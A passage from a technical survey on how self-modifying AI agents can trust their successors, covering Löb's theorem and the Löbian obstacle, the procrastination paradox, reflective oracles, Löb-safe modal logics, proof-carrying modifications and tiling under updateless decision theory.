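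Van Fraassen's own formula is conditional and fails for sentences about later credences, such as B′. The counterpart of B′ here is a sentence φₙ equivalent to "the price of φₙ on day f(n) will be below 0.5". A logical inductor learns not to defer to its later price for φₙ, since the price of "φₙ, and its later price is at least 0.5" tends to 0.

The self-trust theorem avoids this by replacing the sharp condition "the later price is above pₙ" with a weight wₙ. The weight is 0 if the later price is at most pₙ, rises in a straight line to 1 as the price goes from pₙ to pₙ + δₙ, and stays at 1 above that. Writing 𝔼ₙ for the expected value on day n, and 1(φₙ) for the quantity that is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise, the theorem is

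$$\mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n)\cdot w_n\big] \;\gtrsim\; p_n\cdot\mathbb{E}_n\big[w_n\big],$$

where ≳ means that any shortfall on the left tends to 0. Unless the expected weight itself tends to 0, we can divide by it. The result is roughly that, given that the later price will be above pₙ, the probability of φₙ today is at least pₙ. For example, if a logical inductor now thinks φₙ unlikely, but supposes that it will later give φₙ more than 95%, then on that supposition it already gives φₙ about 95% or more.

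The theorem also holds for the sentence about its own later price. With pₙ = 0.49, the later price is so close to 0.5 that the weight is nearly certain to be 1, whether the price is above or below 0.5. The theorem then requires only that φₙ have a probability of at least about 0.49, and its probability is about 0.5. With pₙ = 0.5, the weight is positive only when the later price is above 0.5, and φₙ is then false, so the left side is 0. The expected weight must therefore tend to 0, which means that the market expects the later price to exceed 0.5 by much less than δₙ, if at all.

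## Using probabilistic reflection in an agent that must trust itself

Christiano and his co-authors wanted an AI to be able to trust its own future reasoning. An AI that can edit its program or build a successor first needs a reason to think the result will be safe. It usually can't work out everything the new program will do, because then it would have little use for that program, so it has to rely on general facts about how the successor makes decisions. MIRI's researchers call this problem Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper on it by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares.

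### An agent that acts on proofs

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies an agent with a default action, such as doing nothing. A part of its program that isn't fully trusted may suggest another action, together with a proof in some theory T that this action has at least as much expected utility as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid, or the default action if it isn't. If T proves only truths, the action the agent takes always has at least as much expected utility as the default.

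Suppose the suggestion is to become a successor with the same design, which uses a theory T′. T has to prove that the successor's choice, whatever it is, will be at least as good as the successor's default. T can prove from the successor's program that the successor will either take its default action or take some action b for which T′ proves "b is at least as good as the default". In the second case, T must also prove that if T′ proves this statement about b, then the statement is true. This is an instance of the soundness scheme for T′. If the successor keeps the same theory, so that T′ is T, then T must prove instances of its own soundness scheme.

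### Löb's theorem and the Löbian obstacle

Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 shows what this would cost. Let T be a theory that contains PA and whose axioms an algorithm can list, and write □φ for the sentence "T proves φ". *If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.*

The proof uses the three derivability conditions. If T proves φ, it proves □φ. T also proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ), and it proves □φ → □□φ. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence ψ such that T proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). T then proves each of the following:

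1. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from the definition of ψ and the first two conditions.
2. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), by the second condition.
3. □ψ → □φ, because □ψ implies □□ψ.
4. □ψ → φ, by the assumption that T proves □φ → φ.
5. ψ, because line 4 is equivalent to ψ.
6. □ψ, by the first condition.
7. φ, from lines 4 and 6.

If φ is 0=1, the theorem implies that a theory that proves "if this theory proves 0=1, then 0=1" is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

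Suppose the agent's theory T proves that any action T proves to be at least as good as the default really is at least as good. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that *every* action is at least as good as the default, so the default is the worst possible choice. A sensible T won't prove this, so the agent can't justify a successor that uses the same theory, even an exact copy of itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 paper on "tiling" agents, whose design repeats from one generation to the next.

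An agent can get past the obstacle by weakening its theory at every rewrite. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the soundness scheme for Tₙ. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, but after seven rewrites the agent has only T₀ and can approve no more successors.

The obstacle also affects Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that rewriting is better than carrying on. Fallenstein and Soares also point out that the machine can't prove an action is strictly better than carrying on without ruling out that its own theory is inconsistent. With an inconsistent theory, the machine might accept an invalid argument for what happens to be the best possible action.

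Self-trust is especially difficult for an agent that can read its own source code. *Self-referential theories* (Alexander, 2020) shows that a theory is untrue if it asserts its own truth, identifies a particular program that lists its theorems, and includes some mild further axioms.

### The hope for probabilities

The 2013 result suggested that an agent could avoid the obstacle by giving up proofs. A reflectively consistent P describes its own values with arbitrarily small error, and no strength is lost from one generation to the next. The probabilistic counterpart of Löb's theorem is also false for such a P, so the classical argument against self-trust doesn't apply.

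When Yudkowsky announced the result, he said it did not settle the Löbian obstacle. The group still needed a version of the theory that a computer could use, and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it. The first attempts at such an example ran into a paradox.

### The button that nobody presses

In an infinite sequence of agents, one for each time step, each agent wants a certain button pressed at least once, by itself or a later agent, and doesn't care when. Agent n presses the button unless it can prove in its theory Tₙ that a later agent will. Fallenstein and Soares call the result the procrastination paradox, by analogy with a person who keeps planning to do a job later.

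Suppose each Tₙ proves the soundness scheme for Tₙ₊₁, which would remove the Löbian obstacle. Let Lₙ be the sentence "some agent after agent n presses the button". Agent n can reason in Tₙ:

1. If agent n+1 presses the button, Lₙ is true.
2. If agent n+1 doesn't press it, then by its rule, Tₙ₊₁ proves Lₙ₊₁.
3. Tₙ₊₁ is sound, so Lₙ₊₁ is true, and therefore Lₙ is too.

So Tₙ proves Lₙ. Since this holds for every n, every agent leaves the button alone, and nobody ever presses it.

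Each theory Tₙ therefore proves a false sentence, Lₙ. Because the agents' rule mentions only provability, Lₙ is a sentence of arithmetic, so all models of the theories are nonstandard. The theories are also ω-inconsistent. T₀ proves L₀, which says that some agent after agent 0 presses the button. But for each particular m, T₀ also proves that agent m doesn't press it, by verifying the proof of L_m in T_m. In any model of T₀, the agent who presses the button therefore has a nonstandard number.

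It follows that no program can list an endless chain of sound theories that each prove the next one sound. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did construct a chain of *consistent* theories that each prove the next one sound. One example of such a chain adapts a trick from Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*. Let Tₙ be PA plus every instance of the scheme "if n does not code a ZFC-proof of 0=1, then Tₙ₊₁ is sound". If ZFC is consistent, PA can prove for any particular n that n does not code such a proof, so Tₙ proves Tₙ₊₁ sound.

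If ZFC is consistent, so is T₀. To prove this, first suppose that ZFC is inconsistent, and let K be the smallest code of a ZFC-proof of 0=1. The condition in T_K's axioms then fails, so T_K proves no more than PA. T_{K−1} is equivalent to PA plus the soundness of PA, T_{K−2} adds the soundness of that theory, and so on down to T₀. All of these theories are true in ℕ, so T₀ is consistent. ZFC can carry out this argument, so it proves that either ZFC or T₀ is consistent. If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC would prove that too, and would therefore prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent.

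T₀ proves a false statement about the button. If ZFC is consistent, every Tₙ proves Tₙ₊₁ sound and nobody presses the button. T₀ can prove this conditional, but it also proves that somebody presses the button, so it proves that ZFC is inconsistent. In models of T₀, the chain of trust ends at a nonstandard K.

### A weaker kind of trust that works

Fallenstein's own chain replaces "Tₙ₊₁ is sound" with "Tₙ₊₁ is consistent" in the axioms. A similar argument shows that these theories are all consistent if ZFC is, so the new axioms are true and the theories are sound. Logicians had already proved that such a chain exists. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (2025) credits a theorem of this kind to Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay, who were answering a question from Gaifman. It also notes that the known examples generally depend on self-reference or other ad hoc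 tricks.

Consistency is enough for goals that a single bad event would violate. Take the sentence "at every time t, the world still exists", and suppose a program can check what has happened by any given time. If the sentence were false, Tₙ₊₁ could prove the counterexample, so it would be inconsistent if it also proved the sentence. Since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, it also proves that the sentence is true if Tₙ₊₁ proves it. An agent with this goal can therefore approve an endless series of successors. Their theories get weaker, but Fallenstein shows that from some point on they have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of strength.

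"Somebody presses the button" is not a goal of this kind, because no finite observation refutes it. With these theories, somebody does press the button. If nobody did, every Tₙ would have proved a false statement, Lₙ, which is impossible because the theories are sound.

Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that add up utility over time and give later steps less weight. To compare another action with the default, they add up the action's utility until time t and assume the largest possible utility after that, which gives an upper bound. The action is at least as good as the default exactly when, for every t, this bound is at least as large as every partial sum for the default. If a program can compute the utilities, comparing one bound with one partial sum is a finite calculation.

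### Procrastination in the 2013 logic

According to Fallenstein and Soares, the 2013 logic suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as systems that use proofs. In one version, all the agents share a reflectively consistent P, and agent n leaves the button alone if P(Lₙ) is at least 0.99. In the language of P, "agent n presses the button" is equivalent to "Pr(⌜Lₙ⌝) < 0.99".

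Suppose P(Lₙ) < 0.99 for some n. Lₙ₊₁ implies Lₙ, so P(Lₙ₊₁) < 0.99 too. By outer reflection, P assigns probability 1 to "Pr(⌜Lₙ₊₁⌝) < 0.99", and so also to the statement that agent n+1 presses the button. That statement implies Lₙ, so P(Lₙ) = 1, which contradicts the assumption.

P(Lₙ) is therefore at least 0.99 for every n, and nobody presses the button. This holds for every reflectively consistent P, so choosing a different solution to the fixed-point problem wouldn't help. If every P(Lₙ) is above 0.99, P also gives probability 0 to "agent n presses the button" for each n, while giving more than 0.99 to "somebody presses it". This is the same kind of violation of the Gaifman condition that the sentence H, equivalent to "Pr(⌜H⌝) < 1", produced.

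### Procrastination with a reflective oracle

Reflective oracles, which answer questions about the outputs of programs that can consult the same oracle, avoid nonstandard numbers, but they also permit procrastination. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives a version in which a machine Eₙ is meant to return 1 if agent n or a later agent presses the button. Eₙ first checks whether agent n presses it. If not, Eₙ uses the oracle to produce a random bit with the same distribution as Eₙ₊₁'s output, without running Eₙ₊₁.

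Let eₙ be the probability that Eₙ returns 1. Agent n must press the button if eₙ₊₁ < 1, since pressing is then strictly better than waiting. If eₙ₊₁ = 1, it may do either. Suppose eₙ < 1. Then eₙ₊₁ < 1 as well, so agent n presses the button and eₙ = 1, a contradiction. So eₙ = 1 for every n, every agent is indifferent, and the oracle may have all of them leave the button alone. (It may also have them press it.)

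If nobody presses the button, Eₙ returns 1 only because Eₙ₊₁ does, Eₙ₊₁ only because Eₙ₊₂ does, and so on, as in an endless row of truth-teller sentences. The oracle's answers about each machine are correct, but it is a mistake to treat E₀'s output as evidence that somebody presses the button.

### Does an infinite problem matter?

A commenter on that post found it hard to take the paradox seriously, because many systems of reasoning fail on infinite decision problems and such problems seem very unlikely to arise. The best reply the commenter could give to this objection was that a person sees at once that she has to press the button now, so a formalism that doesn't yield this conclusion fails to capture some of our reasoning.

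Discounting delayed actions is also a simple repair. If each step of delay reduces the value of pressing by 10%, waiting is worth at most 0.9 and pressing is worth 1, so an agent with accurate expectations presses immediately. Fallenstein suggested restricting utilities in this way for reflective oracles, so that sufficiently late actions matter very little. An objection raised in the same discussion is that, for some length of time, a wonderful civilisation that lasts that long and then dies would be almost as good as one that lasts forever.

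The objection about infinity is stronger against the button problem than against the theories. The theory T₀ from the consistent chain proves that a program searching for a contradiction in ZFC will eventually find one. An agent that reasons in T₀ would spend resources to run that program whether or not it discounted the future in the button problem. The agent trusts its successors, but it also holds a false belief about an ordinary computer program.

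### The 5 and 10 problem

An agent also has to predict what would happen if it took actions that it won't take. In the "5 and 10" problem, an agent can take a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill. Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss this problem in *Embedded Agency* (2019), their account of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Their agent knows its own program, looks for proofs about how much it will get if it takes each bill, and takes the one with the higher proven payoff.

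Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the five, it gets $5, and if it takes the ten, it gets $0". Suppose the agent finds a proof of S before any proof that favours the ten. It then takes the five, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because its "if" part is false. So if S is provable in this way, it is true. The agent's theory can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves S. The agent therefore takes the five without having proved anything false.

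An agent that uses probabilistic reflection can still choose the worse action because it is certain that it will. Gary Drescher gave an example in the comments on the 2013 announcement. Let G be the probabilistic liar with threshold 0.1. Action A yields 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, while action B always yields 5. Since P(G) = 0.1, A should be worth 9. But suppose P gives probability 1 to "the agent chooses B". The probability of G conditional on choosing A is then a ratio of two probabilities that are both 0, and outer reflection doesn't constrain it. For example, Pr could give "the agent chooses A" an infinitesimal probability δ, and "the agent chooses A and G is true" the probability 0.95δ. G then seems 95% likely given A, so A seems to be worth only 0.5. The agent therefore chooses B, which is consistent with P.

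Fallenstein had run into similar problems and concluded that outer reflection is too weak for such agents, but strengthening it is difficult. If reflection also had to hold conditional on choosing A, the agent would have to imagine a world in which it chooses A even though its own calculation correctly favours B, which contradicts its rule of choosing the best action. The agent could instead take any action to which it assigns probability 0. It can then coherently imagine choosing A, but only in a world that assigns probability 0 to itself.

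Fallenstein also suggested describing the decision problem as a function from actions to payoffs and evaluating it for each action. In Drescher's example, this gives A its correct value of 9. But someone has to supply the function, and *Embedded Agency* argues that this is a problem for agents inside the world, because the world has no separate input for the agent's action. The agent's own program is just one of the things in the world it has to reason about.

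### Logics that avoid Löb's theorem

Standard logics of knowledge and belief share the problem. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, points out that the proof of Löb's theorem works for any notion that has these properties:

- Self-referential sentences about it exist.
- An agent that believes φ → ψ and φ also believes ψ.
- An agent that believes φ believes that it believes φ (positive introspection).
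- An agent believes every theorem of the logic (necessitation).

The usual logic of knowledge, S5, has the last three properties and the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. If we allow self-reference, Löb's theorem applies to every φ, so the agent knows everything, including contradictions. The usual logic of belief, KD45, replaces that axiom with the axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. By necessitation, the agent believes this new axiom, and by Löb's theorem it therefore believes a contradiction. Ahrenbach calls this a "crash" and argues that we can't avoid it by banning self-reference, because people understand sentences such as "if I know this sentence is true, then 1+1=2".

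Ahrenbach offers two logics that avoid this problem, one for "reasonable" agents and one for "supported" ones. Every normal modal logic, including S5 and KD45, has the second and fourth properties, so the natural axiom to drop in such logics is positive introspection. For belief, dropping it can be enough, because FS has models and its truth predicate has the other three properties and is consistent in the required sense.

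Knowledge is harder. Let K be "the agent knows that", and let φ be equivalent to "the agent doesn't know φ".

1. If Kφ, then φ is true, and so the agent doesn't know φ. So ¬Kφ.
2. This is equivalent to φ, so φ is a theorem.
3. By necessitation, Kφ, which contradicts line 1.

This is Kaplan and Montague's paradox again. It doesn't use positive introspection, so a safe logic of knowledge with unrestricted self-reference also has to weaken the truth axiom or necessitation.

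### Modifications that carry proofs

Programmers can avoid some of these problems by separating the part of a system that checks proofs from the part that changes. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) proposes that a program may modify itself only if each modification comes with a proof that an independent checker accepts. A person, a search procedure or a language model may propose the modification, and nobody has to trust the proposer.

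Amin's example is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The programs it runs can change its rules. One modification lets a number be used as a function, so that "(2 3 4)" evaluates to 24, the product of the three numbers. The proof shows that everything the interpreter could already do still works, so "(+ 1 2)" is still 3. A modification that doubles every numerical result has no such proof, and the checker rejects it.

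The rules for accepting modifications can also change, but only with approval from a gate one level up, just as truth for each language in Tarski's hierarchy is defined in the language above it. The proofs concern the interpreter's behaviour, not the soundness of the checker, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise. The drawback is that the system can never replace the checker on its own. A critic of MIRI's research once proposed requiring a safety proof for every modification, and a defender replied that MIRI's work had begun with this obvious strategy. The difficulty starts when the program tries to replace the part that checks the proofs.

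*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses statistical tests instead of proofs. The AI model stays frozen, and the agent can change only a small add-on and the surrounding software. Each change has to pass a test that keeps the total risk of error within a fixed limit. This guarantee is weaker than a proof, and it depends on a part that the agent can't change.

### Tiling with expected utility

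Demski has given up on the Löbian approach. In *seeking collaborators*, he writes that expected utility is a better model of agents than proof, and that trying to prove a safety condition for every action now seems to him the wrong goal. He also sets reflective oracles aside for studying self-trust, because they let an agent foresee the output of any computation, including its own, and it is easy to trust a successor when one can foresee everything it will do.

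*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines tiling without mentioning proofs. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them never strictly prefers to change them in its later self. The paper studies updateless decision theory, in which an agent judges its actions by the probabilities it had before making any observations. In the version called UDT 1.0, the agent chooses a separate action for each possible observation.

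Their main theorem compares a self-modifying action, which forces the agent to take a particular action later, with simply leaving the later choice open. It needs five assumptions:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | A modification fixes one later action, which can't be another modification |
| Fairness | Forcing a later action is worth as much as taking that action without being forced |
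| Knowledge of the decision procedure | The agent is certain that it will choose whatever it then judges best |
| Action coordination | The later action that looks best on its own is also part of the best pair of actions |
| Faith in joint argmax | The agent expects its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best pair it can identify now |

Fairness implies that a self-modification is worth no more than some pair of unforced actions, and therefore no more than the best pair. The last assumption implies that the agent expects to do at least as well by leaving the later choice to its future self. The other two assumptions ensure that its future self will make that choice. So the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

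An agent can fail to coordinate with its past or future self. Suppose someone offers an agent a red button and a green one, erases its memory, tells it that this is its second turn, and makes the same offer again. Two green choices earn the agent $10, two red ones earn it $5, and a mixed pair earns nothing. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it chooses red on the other turn, red has an expected value of $4 and green only $2. It may therefore choose red on both turns and earn $5 instead of $10. Such an agent would do better to force itself to choose green.

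Demski and colleagues criticise their own theorem on two grounds. First, its assumptions involve expectations about expectations, so the agent needs a probability distribution that can describe itself. The 2013 construction could supply one, but not one an agent can compute. Second, faith in joint argmax requires the agent to know how good its later choice will be without knowing what the choice is, as if a chess player knew the value of her next move before finding it. That nearly violates the requirement that the agent shouldn't need to predict its successor in detail. They expect a better theorem to need a version of logical induction that reasons sensibly about actions as well as sentences.

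*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to remove the last weakness. If the agent overestimates or underestimates its later choice by at most ε, the theorem still holds with an error of ε, because the later steps of the proof don't magnify it. The note argues that a learning agent's average error over time tends to 0 under further assumptions, for instance that the agent's choices for different observations are independent, or that the agent keeps exploring. Like the theorems about logical inductors, this would limit the error in the long run but not when the agent decides whether to rewrite itself.

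Tiling is also not enough for good behaviour. In the procrastination paradox, every agent is content to leave its successor unmodified, but no agent ever presses the button.
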